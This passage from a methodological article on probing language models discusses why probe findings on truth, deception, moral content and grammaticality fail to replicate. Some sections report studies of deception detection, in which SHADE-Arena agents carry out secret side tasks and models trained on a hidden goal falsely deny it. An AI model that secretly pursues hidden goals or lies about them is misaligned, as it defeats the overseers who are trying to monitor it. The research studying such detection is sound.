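$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Cooney used a model to re-check the labels in one part of Liars' Bench, where other models answer questions about hazardous topics. The checking model disagreed with 34 per cent of the "lying" labels and 13 per cent of the "honest" ones. If every disagreement were a labelling error, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 0.77. Such errors can't explain an AUROC of 0.157, because they pull the AUROC towards 0.5 and reverse the ranking only when the two error rates add up to more than 1.

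The formula also implies that random label errors are rare in any dataset on which a probe scores 0.993, since $a + b$ can then be at most 0.014. Wrong labels can still be common if they follow a pattern the probe can learn, as in Kumar's facts dataset. A high score within the dataset shows that the labels are predictable, but finding out whether they are correct requires re-grading the replies.

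### Training on 28 families

One response to narrow training data is to collect much broader data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations in 28 families that differ in topic or format. They mostly define a falsehood as a statement by the model that contradicts something already established in the conversation, which makes the labels easier to check. They estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong.

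Nineteen of the families add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing dataset. After an honest answer, "Yes" is honest and "No" is deceptive, and after a deceptive answer the labels are reversed. With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the reply nor the honesty of the earlier answer predicts the label on its own, so a probe has to combine the two.

The resulting probes transferred well. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks in which some agents have a secret side task, the best probe detected the steps that served the side task with an AUROC of 0.987. The comparison steps included some that the same agents took before starting the side task, with the secret instruction already in their context. A probe that recognised only the instruction would therefore score about 0.83 for the largest Qwen model, given the numbers of steps of each type. But the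 best monitor that used only the text of the agents' actions reached 0.977, so most of what the probe detected was also visible in the text.

In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the textual clue by having two models deny the same hidden goal, which only one had been trained to pursue. The transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models trained this way, the median AUROC was 0.908. Asking the model a question about its honesty and comparing how likely it was to answer "Yes" or "No" did about as well, at 0.913.

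It is less clear that the number of families produced this success. To separate variety from quantity, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained 640 probes on one model, varying the number of families at fixed numbers of conversations. More families gave a clear gain in 16 of 108 comparisons, 15 of them at 6,000 conversations. With 39,000 conversations, going from 14 to 28 families changed the average score by at most 0.005. More conversations helped more consistently. Going from 39,000 to the full training set raised the score for all 12 combinations of probe and model, but by no more than 0.01 in ten of them.

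The choice of test may partly explain these small effects. Scores in SHADE-Arena were already close to the maximum, so variety could not raise them much. The test also had the same format as most of the training data. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for "Yes" from its score for "No". As with a minimal pair, this removes much of the context's contribution to both scores. The follow-up question may therefore explain much of the transfer, and a test of variety alone would need a format that none of the 28 families contains.

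## Case 5: moral content

Between June and August 2026, Reblitz-Richardson published three papers on how language models represent morality. All three use the same 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, and all three report that moral content is easy to read from a model's activations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) tested whether the parts of a model that affect its moral judgements are specific to morality. These parts affected moral judgements on new examples, but they affected judgements about manners, prudence and taste just as much.

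### Three papers, one dataset

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, generated 1,200 pairs from hand-written examples. Automatic checks compared the lengths of the two sentences in each pair, removed duplicates and searched the neutral sentences for moral keywords. Reblitz-Richardson then drew 40 pairs for each of six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Moral Foundations Theory, a theory from psychology, treats these concerns as the basis of moral judgement.

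The June paper tracked the probes' accuracy as OLMo-2 1B trained. Because accuracy levelled off early, Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise could be added to the test activations before accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Deeper layers tolerated far more noise, but most of the difference disappeared when the noise was scaled to the size of the activations, which are about eight times larger in those layers.

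*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared this model with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 64 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. The paper found no experts that specialised in morality, which would have been convenient to monitor or modify. At the best layer, the probe for every expert scored above 84 per cent. Probes on both models reached a peak accuracy of 99.0 per cent, but those on OLMoE failed at noise levels 4.2 times lower (a figure caption in the paper gives 5.1).

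Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six concerns and compared their directions. The average cosine between them was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral properties such as tense and topic. The paper concludes that the model represents the six concerns separately, but with a shared component. Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the noise test with these probes. The two models differed by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 when the noise was proportional to the activations.

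Repeated work on the same pairs corrected a misleading measure, but it could not reveal a problem with the pairs themselves, because an artefact in them would affect all three papers in the same way. Word counts alone classify 86 per cent of the sentences correctly, so a second model that reaches 99 per cent adds little evidence that either model represents morality. Identical sentences were still the right choice for comparing two models, because a difference in the results then can't come from the sentences.

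Some of the pairs are also questionable. One moral sentence in the pool begins "Offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm", and its neutral partner begins "Offering directions to someone lost in a new city". Helping a lost stranger is also an act of care, so a probe that separates these sentences may be responding to the danger in the first one rather than to moral content.

In an earlier version of the pairs, some neutral sentences had moral content, and the results for liberty were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed those sentences. Removing differences within pairs in tone, and in whether a sentence was about a living thing, lowered accuracy in the early layers, especially in the mixture-of-experts model. The earlier probes had probably been using those differences.

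Only one check used sentences from outside the project. Reblitz-Richardson took 30 short scenarios, five for each concern, from a set psychologists published in 2015, and computed six new directions in OLMo-2 7B. The average cosine between these directions reached 0.62, which the paper presents as a replication of the shared component. But this analysis compared all six groups of scenarios with the same neutral sentences, which alone can produce a high cosine. In the paper's control, six non-moral properties that shared one set of neutral sentences had an average cosine of 0.53.

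The directions from the two datasets were weakly aligned, with cosines from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Cosines between random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so the alignment is probably not due to chance. But it may come entirely from the component that all six concerns share. If the model represents care in particular, the two care directions should be closer to each other than to the fairness directions, but the paper gives cosines between the datasets only for matching concerns.

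### When the context decides

The June paper included a second dataset of 200 hand-written pairs, 50 of each of four types, designed so that no single word settles the moral question. The last column gives the accuracy of a text-only baseline that counts words.

| What differs | Example | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother | 0.64 |
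| Recipient | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

The baseline reached 0.63 on all 200 pairs together, compared with 0.86 on the first set. Average probe accuracy reached 0.70 after 1,000 training steps for the first set and about 5,000 for the second. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model first learns to distinguish morally loaded words and later to combine words with their context.

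The delay alone is weak evidence for this, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, because probes succeed earlier on datasets that a word-count baseline classifies more accurately. That baseline scored 0.80 on a third dataset, about sentiment, and 0.59 on a fourth, about grammar. The probes reached 0.70 on these after 2,000 and 6,000 steps respectively, so across all four datasets, probes succeeded earlier where the baseline was higher. The two moral datasets also have different labels. The first contrasts moral with neutral sentences, and the second contrasts right with wrong conduct, so results on the second don't replicate the original claim.

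For better evidence, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three of the four types and tested it on the fourth. The types share almost no contrasting words, so memorising "humiliate" would not help a probe on pairs about hungry and wealthy strangers. In the fully trained model, accuracy averaged 0.848 across the four held-out types and ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. A word-count baseline reached 0.598 on the same test.

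This rules out memorised words as an explanation, but perhaps not similar words. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "deprive" all have negative connotations, so a probe for unpleasant words could transfer from motives to consequences without using the context. The recipient pairs are the best evidence against this explanation. In the published examples, the unpleasant word belongs to the right action, as in giving bread to the hungry stranger, so a probe for unpleasant words should get these pairs backwards. However, the text-only scores count a classifier that is always wrong as always right. If the transfer scores follow the same rule, a reversed result would look like a success. A baseline that uses each word's vector without its context would help to test whether connotation explains the transfer.

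The paper also describes three controls that Reblitz-Richardson did not run:

- holding out every pair that contains a particular word, such as "betray";
- testing the probe on paraphrases;
- testing it on pairs where a surface cue, such as sentence length, no longer matches the label.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that the test on held-out types makes the first and last of these unnecessary, and leaves paraphrases to future work. At best, this argument applies to the 200 pairs. It does not establish what the probes on the original 240 pairs detect, and both August papers rely on those.

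The August paper on the six concerns leaves out a further control, for emotion. Moral sentences are often emotionally charged, so the component that the six directions share could represent emotion rather than morality. Reblitz-Richardson proposes testing this with pairs that are emotional but not moral. Liga and colleagues ran a related test with pairs that call for a non-moral judgement.

### Three explanations for a moral answer

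Liga and colleagues studied prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model may continue with "justified" or "wrong". A component that affects this answer could be responding to the moral content, to any judgement of conduct against a norm, or only to the word "morally". Every such prompt contains all three, so a dataset of only these prompts can't show which one the component responds to.

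The main components in the study were attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model has hundreds of them. To measure a head's effect, Liga and colleagues used minimal pairs with a better and a worse version. They ran the worse version but replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, then recorded how the model's answer changed. With $S_i$ as the total probability of 14 positive words such as "right" minus that of 14 negative words such as "wrong", the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$ is

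$$e_{ih} = S_i(\text{worse version, } h \text{ from better version}) - S_i(\text{worse version})$$

and the head's share of all the effects on that pair is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

An initial search used 73 moral pairs ending in "is morally" and 32 control pairs about neutral matters, such as the weather in Paris. In each of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the search selected the ten heads whose effects were most clearly larger on the moral pairs. Liga and colleagues then wrote new pairs to find out what these heads respond to.

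| Standard | Example | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / Mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / Avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming / Hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
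| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories. Liga and colleagues kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators chose the intended better version and at least four saw the intended kind of standard (moral, some other norm, or none). Nine of the 15 rejected pairs were meant to be moral, but too few annotators saw them as mainly moral. The researchers fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before running any model on the new pairs.

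They presented every pair both with and without the word "morally" at the end. If the ten heads respond to moral content, their share should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. If the heads respond to norms of any kind, the two shares should be equal. If they respond to the word itself, the shares should again be equal, but the heads should lose most of their effect when the word is missing.

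With the word present, the heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5 per cent interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), and the heads' share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. Liga and colleagues had decided in advance that ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 were too close to 1 to matter. Both intervals lie within that range, so the results favour the second explanation. The ratios for individual models varied more, from 0.83 to 1.22 with the word and from 0.70 to 1.08 without it.

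One variation produced a slightly different result. Each prompt in the main tests began with two sentences about something good (a sunny day at the beach) and something bad (a flat tyre). When Liga and colleagues left these out, the ratio with "morally" rose to 1.12 (95 per cent interval 1.05 to 1.18), a small preference for moral pairs.

### The effect survives, the label changes

The heads do affect the model's judgements. Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of all ten with their averages, which removes whatever depends on the particular prompt. With "morally" in the prompt, the model's preference for the better version fell by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. Without the word, the preference fell by 18 and 21 per cent.

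The same team wrote the new pairs and reused the ending "is morally", so the pairs are not an independent dataset. A stricter test used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgement. Half describe acceptable conduct, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable conduct, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the model's scores for the two groups by a median of 37 to 39 per cent, depending on the prompt. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent.

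The ETHICS result is good evidence that the heads matter beyond the sentences used to find them. It doesn't test the new interpretation, because it includes no comparable scenarios about prudence or manners. The effect also seems to depend partly on how the model has to answer. When models had to choose between two versions labelled A and B, the ten heads mattered more than any of 20 random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models.

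Even "normative" may be too narrow a label for these heads. Their share was about a fifth larger on pairs about other norms than on descriptive pairs, but the norm pairs were about people and the descriptive pairs were all about things. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 66 more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Three language models answered the annotators' questions about these pairs, and 58 passed. The annotators did not rate them, which makes this evidence a little weaker. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on the norm pairs (ratio 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.09). With the word, it was about halfway between the shares for norms and for things. At least half of the apparent sensitivity to norms therefore came from the presence of a person.

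### How the first search overstated specificity

The initial search had made the same heads look specific to moral content. Liga and colleagues describe three ways this kind of search can mislead.

Comparing raw effects can overstate how specific a head is to moral content. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on the controls. It is unlikely that all 442 are dedicated to morality, since the average effect across all heads was 2.25 times larger on the moral pairs. Dividing each head's effect by the total for that pair removes this general difference. The model's top head had a raw effect 4.64 times as large on moral pairs as on controls, but its share of the total was only 2.41 times as large.

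Another problem was that heads were tested on the same pairs used to select them. A search through hundreds of heads favours those whose values on these pairs are high partly by chance. In a pilot on Llama-3.2-1B, the top head's share was 2.43 times as large on the original moral pairs as on 81 pairs about other norms. The two versions in each of those 81 pairs also differed in more words than those in the original pairs, so selection may not explain the whole ratio.

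To measure the effect of selection, Liga and colleagues repeated the search in both directions on the new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, ten heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on the pairs about other norms. For ten heads chosen on half of the pairs about other norms, the equivalent ratio, of other norms to moral, was 1.01. These results also answer the objection that the initial search had missed the truly moral heads.

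The remaining problem was that the control prompts ended in phrases such as "is typically" rather than "is morally", so the ending was confounded with the content. In the pilot, where both kinds of pair ended in "is morally", the general difference in raw effects almost disappeared, falling from a factor of 2.25 to 1.03.

The different endings had an even greater effect on the search for features. Liga and colleagues used 14 sparse autoencoders on seven of the models. In each one, they found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral from neutral pairs. They then swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activation of 91 such features.

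| Content | Original ending | Exchanged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 ("morally") | 0.007 ("typically") |
| Neutral | 0.001 (mostly "typically") | 0.096 ("morally") |

The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 dictionaries. With "morally" at the end, descriptive pairs activated the features 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as moral pairs did. Even a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" produced nearly full activation. Without the word, the features' activation on moral pairs fell to 1 to 33 per cent of its previous level. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the effect of "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had hardly any effect, so the features mostly respond to the last word of the prompt.

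The feature result is less informative about the models than the result for heads. With "morally" present, 13 of the 14 dictionaries captured essentially none of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so the models could have features for moral content that these dictionaries missed.

### What remains specific to morality

The models do distinguish moral matters from others. When Liga and colleagues gave them five examples and then asked what each phrase was "a matter of", every model favoured the annotators' standard on 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A linear classifier could also identify the intended standard from the output of the ten heads, with a median accuracy of 83 per cent, but it did equally well with ten random heads. The information seems to be available almost everywhere, as Reblitz-Richardson found with the 64 experts, so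 finding it in a component reveals little about what that component does.

This information has a small effect on the answers. Liga and colleagues removed or altered the direction associated with words such as "morality" in eight models with up to three billion parameters. In seven of them, the preference for the better version fell by 2 to 11 per cent on moral pairs, and by less or not at all on other pairs.

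Differences in topic could explain part of this, because moral pairs tend to mention different things from pairs about prudence. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 23 "twins", which differ almost only in who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is a matter of prudence. When they removed a set of neurons that had seemed to affect only moral judgements, both kinds of judgement weakened about equally on the twins, so those neurons mostly respond to the situation.

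A classifier trained on the main pairs, however, picked out the moral twin about 90 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence that moral content is readable than the agreement between the three earlier papers. It comes from a different team using different sentences and model families, and the twins are worded so similarly that vocabulary could give the classifier little help. But the twins contrast only morality with prudence, and a classifier could tell them apart by detecting whether a sentence mentions another person.

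## What the five cases share, and how to read a failed replication

In all five cases, something other than the property under study predicted the label in the original dataset, and a later study removed that link. The table gives one re-test for each case.

| Claim | Original dataset | What the re-test changed | Result | What remained of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction separates true from false statements | Mostly affirmative sentences on six topics | Added "not" | Accuracy on science statements fell from about 0.82 to about 0.39 | A direction that works across topics and negation, for simple factual statements |
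| Models represent deduction, induction and abduction separately | One benchmark for each type | Subtracted whatever the benchmark predicted | Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance, as it had to | Undecided |
| Models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use | Benchmark questions and chat messages | Rewrote chat messages as exam questions and added test prompts in free text | The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewrites as tests | The activations separate the four groups of prompts, perhaps only by source |
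| A linear probe detects deception | Facts stated under honest and deceptive instructions | Used ten datasets with other kinds of lies | AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 | Detection in some settings |
| Certain attention heads respond to moral content | Moral and neutral prompts | Added pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence | The heads mattered about as much for the added pairs | The heads affect judgements of conduct in general |

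Only the deception re-test used fully independent datasets. The negated sentences reused the original facts, Sahoo and colleagues reanalysed a single dataset, and the other two re-tests kept some of the original prompts or their endings. Independence also makes a failed replication harder to interpret. Natarajan and colleagues changed the topics, the formats, the kinds of lies and the language model at once, so their low scores have many possible causes, whereas adding "not" changed only one thing.

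None of the five re-tests showed that models lack the property being tested. In four cases, a new classifier could still predict the labels from the activations, and the reasoning study gives no evidence either way. "Failed to replicate" therefore covers several outcomes that call for different responses.

### Six outcomes

| Outcome | Sign | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to chance | AUROC near 0.5 in every subgroup | The probe relied on an artefact that the new data lack; the new labels are close to random; the analysis used another layer or other tokens | Train a new probe on the new data and re-grade a sample of the labels |
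| Below chance | AUROC well under 0.5 | An artefact now predicts the opposite label; the labels are swapped or consistently wrong | Vary the suspected artefact separately from the property |
| Smaller effect | A lower score that still beats the text-only baseline | An artefact or the choice of the best layer inflated the original score; the new items are harder or their labels noisier; the probe had less training data | Compare the margins over the baseline, using equal amounts of data |
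| Success on some sub-types | High scores in some subgroups and low ones in others | The property is really several; the subgroups differ in format; some labels are wrong | Test every sub-type in every format |
| Same score, different direction | A new probe does as well, but its direction is unlike the old one | Each dataset has its own artefact; the model carries the property along many directions; small samples make the directions unstable | Exchange the probes and compare directions from two halves of one dataset |
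| Same effect, new description | The effect is as large on controls that lack the property | The model responds to something broader; the controls share a cue with the original items | Add controls that lack the broader property too |

A score near chance needs checking before anyone explains it, because two opposite results can average out. A probe that learned only the polarity-sensitive direction from Bürger and colleagues would have an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. On an equal mixture of the two, its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as for a probe that had learned nothing.

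A probe's threshold can also cause a replication to fail. If a change of format shifts all the activations, a probe may put every new item in the same class and get half of them right, even though it still ranks true items above false ones. This lowers accuracy but not AUROC. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give an extreme example from vision models. They trained probes to predict the positions of objects in cartoon scenes, then applied them to the same scenes drawn in another style. The share of variance explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect) was as low as −58.8, far worse than always predicting the average. The predictions still correlated with the true positions at 0.65, compared with 0.91 within a style. Using half of the new images to rescale the predictions raised $R^2$ to between 0.16 and 0.31.

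An AUROC well below 0.5 is in some ways more informative than one near 0.5, because the probe must still be tracking something that predicts the label. Noisy labels alone rarely produce it. The easiest check is whether someone swapped the 0s and 1s. The next is whether the reversal depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi did this for truth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, training probes on affirmative statements about cities and testing them on negated ones. The AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the same procedure worked well in the middle layers.

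They then measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lay along each of the two directions from Bürger and colleagues. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of the difference and the general truth direction for about 0.1. The shares were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction dominated after that. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would therefore have reported a failed replication, even though probing a middle layer would have reproduced the finding.

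The choice of model may matter in the same way. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the failure on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. That is plausible, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, so a probe that drops from 0.98 to 0.55 would count as having replicated.

When an effect shrinks, the margin over a text-only baseline is more informative than the raw score. Reblitz-Richardson's probes levelled off at 0.96 on the original moral pairs and 0.77 on pairs where the answer depends on context. A word-count baseline reached 0.86 and 0.63, so the margin grew from 0.10 to 0.14. The two margins aren't strictly comparable, because the margin on the original pairs couldn't exceed 0.14. Probes on a grammar dataset also levelled off at 0.77, so 0.77 may be the limit of a linear probe on averaged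 activations rather than of the model's knowledge. Reblitz-Richardson proposes repeating the comparison on larger models. If the moral score rises with size and the grammar score doesn't, the model's knowledge probably limited the moral score.

Uneven success across sub-types is harder to interpret. When Natarajan and colleagues trained the deception probe with instructions about lying under pressure, its lowest score, on a set of MASK questions, rose from 0.374 to 0.697. This could mean that lying under pressure is a distinct kind of deception, or just that the new instructions resemble the wording of MASK. The researchers also chose these instructions because they produced the best score on this same test.

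New data can introduce artefacts of their own, which matters most when the conclusion is that an old effect needs a new description. In the non-moral norm pairs that Liga and colleagues added to search for features, the two versions differed by 7.7 tokens on average, compared with 4.2 in the moral pairs. In 81 per cent of the added pairs, the two versions shared no opening words. A component that responds only to how much of a sentence changes would respond differently to the two sets, whatever their content.

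### What a failed transfer test leaves open

Whether a failed transfer test counts against a claim depends on what the claim requires to carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, discusses this question for findings about the parts of a model. Researchers usually study one or a few models and want to draw conclusions about language models in general, but rarely specify which population their sample represents. Trott lists five respects in which a part of one model may correspond to a part of another:

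- function: it does the same job;
- development: it appears at a similar point in training;
- position: it sits in a similar place, such as the middle layers;
- relation: it interacts with other parts in the same way;
- configuration: it occupies a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

A finding can replicate in one respect and not in another. Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine random seeds for each. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their positions in the model varied much more than their timing.

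The same distinction between function and configuration applies to datasets, since a probing dataset is a sample of texts. A new probe trained on new data can support the functional claim that the activations carry information about truth. The claim that a particular direction represents truth is about configuration, and it holds only if that direction also works on the new data. A failed transfer test counts against this claim, but the activations may still carry information about truth.

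Poulis and colleagues report a clear example. They trained a probe on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and it reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those statements were true. Poulis and colleagues think the model can judge two cities by comparing two facts but has to count when there are five. They acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length, since the five-city statements are also longer.

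Combining retraining with the transfer test gives four possible outcomes. If both the old and the new probe fail, the new labels may be wrong, the new dataset may be too small, or the model may lack the property. If the old probe succeeds and the new one fails, the new dataset is probably too small to train on. If both succeed, the replication supports the claim, unless the datasets share an artefact. The fourth outcome, in which the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, is common and difficult to interpret.

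In that situation, the new probe may rely on an artefact of its own. Probes can also read some information from an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues found in a simulation that a linear probe could recover two hidden quantities almost perfectly from a network with random weights once the network had about 100 units. In DINOv3, a trained vision model, probes for object positions reached an $R^2$ of 0.88. Tuned probes still reached 0.66 on the same architecture with random weights. Running the new probe on an untrained copy of the model gives a more realistic baseline than 0.5.

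Comparing the two directions helps to find out what happened, but a low cosine between them doesn't settle it, as Roger's twenty truth probes showed. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the old and new probes and $\delta_2$ the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation in the new dataset. The old probe separates those averages by

$$w_1^\top \delta_2$$

which can be large even if $w_1^\top w_2$ is zero. A probe trained by logistic regression doesn't simply point along $\delta_2$, because it also avoids directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new truth directions were almost at right angles to the old ones, but transfer dropped sharply only in certain layers.

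A low cosine may also reflect too little data. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe for each moral concern on 64 sentences, although each probe had 2,049 parameters. The cosine between directions trained on two halves of the same dataset gives a ceiling for the comparison. If that cosine is 0.4, then a cosine of 0.35 between two datasets is close agreement.

The most useful further step is to train one probe on both datasets together and test it on a third. If it works there, the model probably has a shared direction that the original dataset was too narrow to isolate, as happened when Marks and Tegmark mixed affirmative and negated statements. The third dataset is essential because a linear probe with more dimensions than training examples can usually fit two unrelated artefacts at once.

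### New combinations of familiar properties

A probe can fail on new data even though the model represents the property the same way as before. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. Their own experiments show why it isn't sufficient. To argue that it isn't necessary, they rely on *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. The concepts' directions then can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other.

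Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model adds $(1, 0)$ for concept A, $(0, 1)$ for concept B and $(-1, -1)$ for concept C. Each training text contains either A and B or B and C. A probe for A that uses the difference between the average activations of these two groups gives an activation $(x, y)$ the score $2x + y - 0.5$, and it predicts that A is present when the score is positive.

| Concepts in the text | Activation | Is A present? | Probe's score |
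|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (training) | (1, 1) | Yes | 2.5 |
| B and C (training) | (−1, 0) | No | −2.5 |
| A and C (new) | (0, −1) | Yes | −1.5 |

The probe misclassifies the new combination, even though the model adds $(1, 0)$ for A every time. In the training texts, A was present exactly when C was absent, and this confound led the probe to use both. Training on all three combinations would fix this, since a threshold of −0.5 on the first number classifies them all correctly.

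More training data may not be enough. When concepts vary in strength and greatly outnumber the dimensions, there may be no straight boundary that separates activations with concept A from those without it, even though a nonlinear method can separate them. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear recovery needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear recovery about 920. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions. In their simulations with up to 500 concepts, the best nonlinear method they trained reached an accuracy of 0.92 on combinations of concepts left out of training, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe.

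The evidence from real language models is much weaker. On eight ordinary text-classification datasets, the same nonlinear method beat a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B by only 0.2 points on average. None of these datasets left out known combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public dataset of natural text that does. So anyone who defends a failed probe on these grounds should have to show that a nonlinear probe, or a linear one trained on a wider range of combinations, works on the new data.

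### Grammaticality carries over

Some findings do carry over to other datasets. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of grammatical error detects others. They used 40 datasets, each covering a different construction, from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". For 25 language models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in one dataset, then used it as a probe on all 40.

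They counted a probe as successful if its accuracy exceeded that of probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. On average, 55.9 per cent of the combinations succeeded. For activations at the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 7.8 per cent in the smallest model to 94.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out combinations from the same area of grammar lowered the success rate by only about 2 points, although accuracy was 6.6 points higher within an area than between areas.

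The criterion is lenient, since a probe with 56 per cent accuracy could pass. In the five models with the strongest results, accuracy on English averaged about 67 per cent. The significance test compared 100 probes fitted to overlapping samples of the same sentences, so it mainly measures whether the result is stable for that dataset. BLiMP's datasets all come from one project, but Li and Kim also trained probes on sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then applied them to all 67 BLiMP datasets. The best model succeeded on 94 per cent of them and the smallest on 13 per cent. This tests transfer between independent sources, and most of the models did reasonably well.

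They also tested whether the probes were detecting something other than grammaticality. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on only about 11 per cent of datasets about other properties, such as plausibility and truth.

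The variety of errors makes this result more convincing than a higher score on more uniform data, because a cue such as the ending of "likes" is little help in detecting a misplaced word. By contrast, *Rift* reports a perfect AUROC for deception in all six transfers between three domains of factual knowledge. But all three domains used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that template.

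## Why small sets of pairs give unstable results

Two probing studies can also disagree because one of them used too few pairs. Reblitz-Richardson's moral dataset, for example, has 40 pairs for each moral concern, with 32 for training a probe and 8 for testing it, and the activations have 2,048 dimensions.

### Any labelling fits

The 32 training pairs contain 64 texts. Let $H$ be the table of their activations, with one row for each text, and let $y$ be the list of labels, with 1 for moral and −1 for neutral. A probe fits the training data perfectly if

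$$Hw = y$$

This is a set of 64 equations with 2,048 unknowns. It has a solution for every possible $y$ unless one of the activations is an exact weighted sum of the others, which almost never happens in so many dimensions. The probe can therefore fit practically all of the $2^{64}$ ways to label 64 texts, including labels assigned by coin toss, so training accuracy of 100 per cent is no evidence that the model represents morality. Minimal pairs don't prevent this, because the probe can still separate the similar activations of a pair by using larger weights.

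Many different directions fit the same 64 texts, so the one that training finds depends heavily on which pairs the researcher wrote. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with repeats allowed. Over 200 draws for each probe, the average cosine between the new directions and the original one was 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and almost always above 0.80 in later ones. Reblitz-Richardson counted anything above 0.80 as stable.

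That threshold is more lenient than it looks, because every draw reuses the original pairs. For a probe that takes the difference between two averages, a bootstrap cosine of $c$ implies that directions from two separate sets of 32 pairs would have a cosine of roughly

$$r = 2 - \frac{1}{c^2}$$

When $c$ is 0.80, $r$ is only 0.44. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes by a different method, so this is a rough guide. Noise of this size also lowers the cosines between different concerns, so the published average of 0.26 may understate how similar the six moral directions are.

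### Seven out of eight

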